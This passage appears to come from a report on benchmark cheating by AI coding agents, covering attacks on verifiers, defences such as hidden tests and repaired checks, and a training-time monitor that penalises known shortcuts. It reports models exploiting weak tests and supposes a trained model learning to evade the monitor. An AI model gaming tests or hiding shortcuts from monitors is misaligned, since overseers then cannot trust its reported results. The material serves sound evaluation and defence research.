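METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-bench Pro. Counting them as successes treats a leaked answer as evidence of ability, and the same error occurs when a training pipeline misses an exploit.

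### How much the defences help

Hiding the tests makes some attacks harder. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 67 from a related science benchmark, both with and without access to the tests. The attacks succeeded on two Terminal-Bench tasks and one science task, and only when the model had seen the tests. Three successes are too few to estimate how much hiding the tests helps.

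Another defence is to look for gaps in the tests using wrong solutions, either written deliberately or already submitted by agents. Rajan had a model write a test for each wrong patch and kept the test only if the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. This produced a usable test for 290 of 324 wrong patches that fuller checks had found in SWE-smith's trajectories. Running the reference fix is essential because in an earlier experiment the reference fix failed 65 of 105 model-written tests (62%), and adding those tests would have made the verifier reject correct repairs.

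A test that blocks one wrong patch may still miss another. Rajan cites a method that addresses this by alternating between a model that attacks the verifier and one that repairs it. On Terminal-Bench, this reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Tasks can also remain exploitable after human repair. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2 and repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version. The model could see the tests in one of its two attempts, so an agent without that access might find fewer exploits.

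For tasks that ask for scientific results, Rajan used a simpler method that needs no attacking model. A program took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only a table's number of rows and its minimum value, so it accepted a table with the main results missing. Rajan repaired four of the five. None of these weaknesses had come up in the attacks, which suggests the two methods find different faults.

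It is less certain how much such repairs improve a trained model. Rajan cites an experiment with short Python problems in which leaky tests changed scores on problems kept out of training by only 0.20 points. Larger repository tasks offer more opportunities to cheat, and on these tasks *The Verification Horizon* reports a much bigger effect from monitoring the agent during reinforcement learning.

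The monitor records an agent's commands, edits and network access, and it lowers the reward when they match a known shortcut, such as looking up the original pull request. A reviewing model regularly examines new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with one | All passes |
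|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With the monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the ordinary benchmark but solves far fewer tasks without shortcuts, though it may have been able to solve some of the others honestly and didn't try. The 0.6% counts only shortcuts that the monitor can detect. Because the same monitor was used in training, the model trained with it may have learned in some cases to avoid detection instead of giving up shortcuts. A separate detector not used in training would give a better estimate of how much cheating remained.
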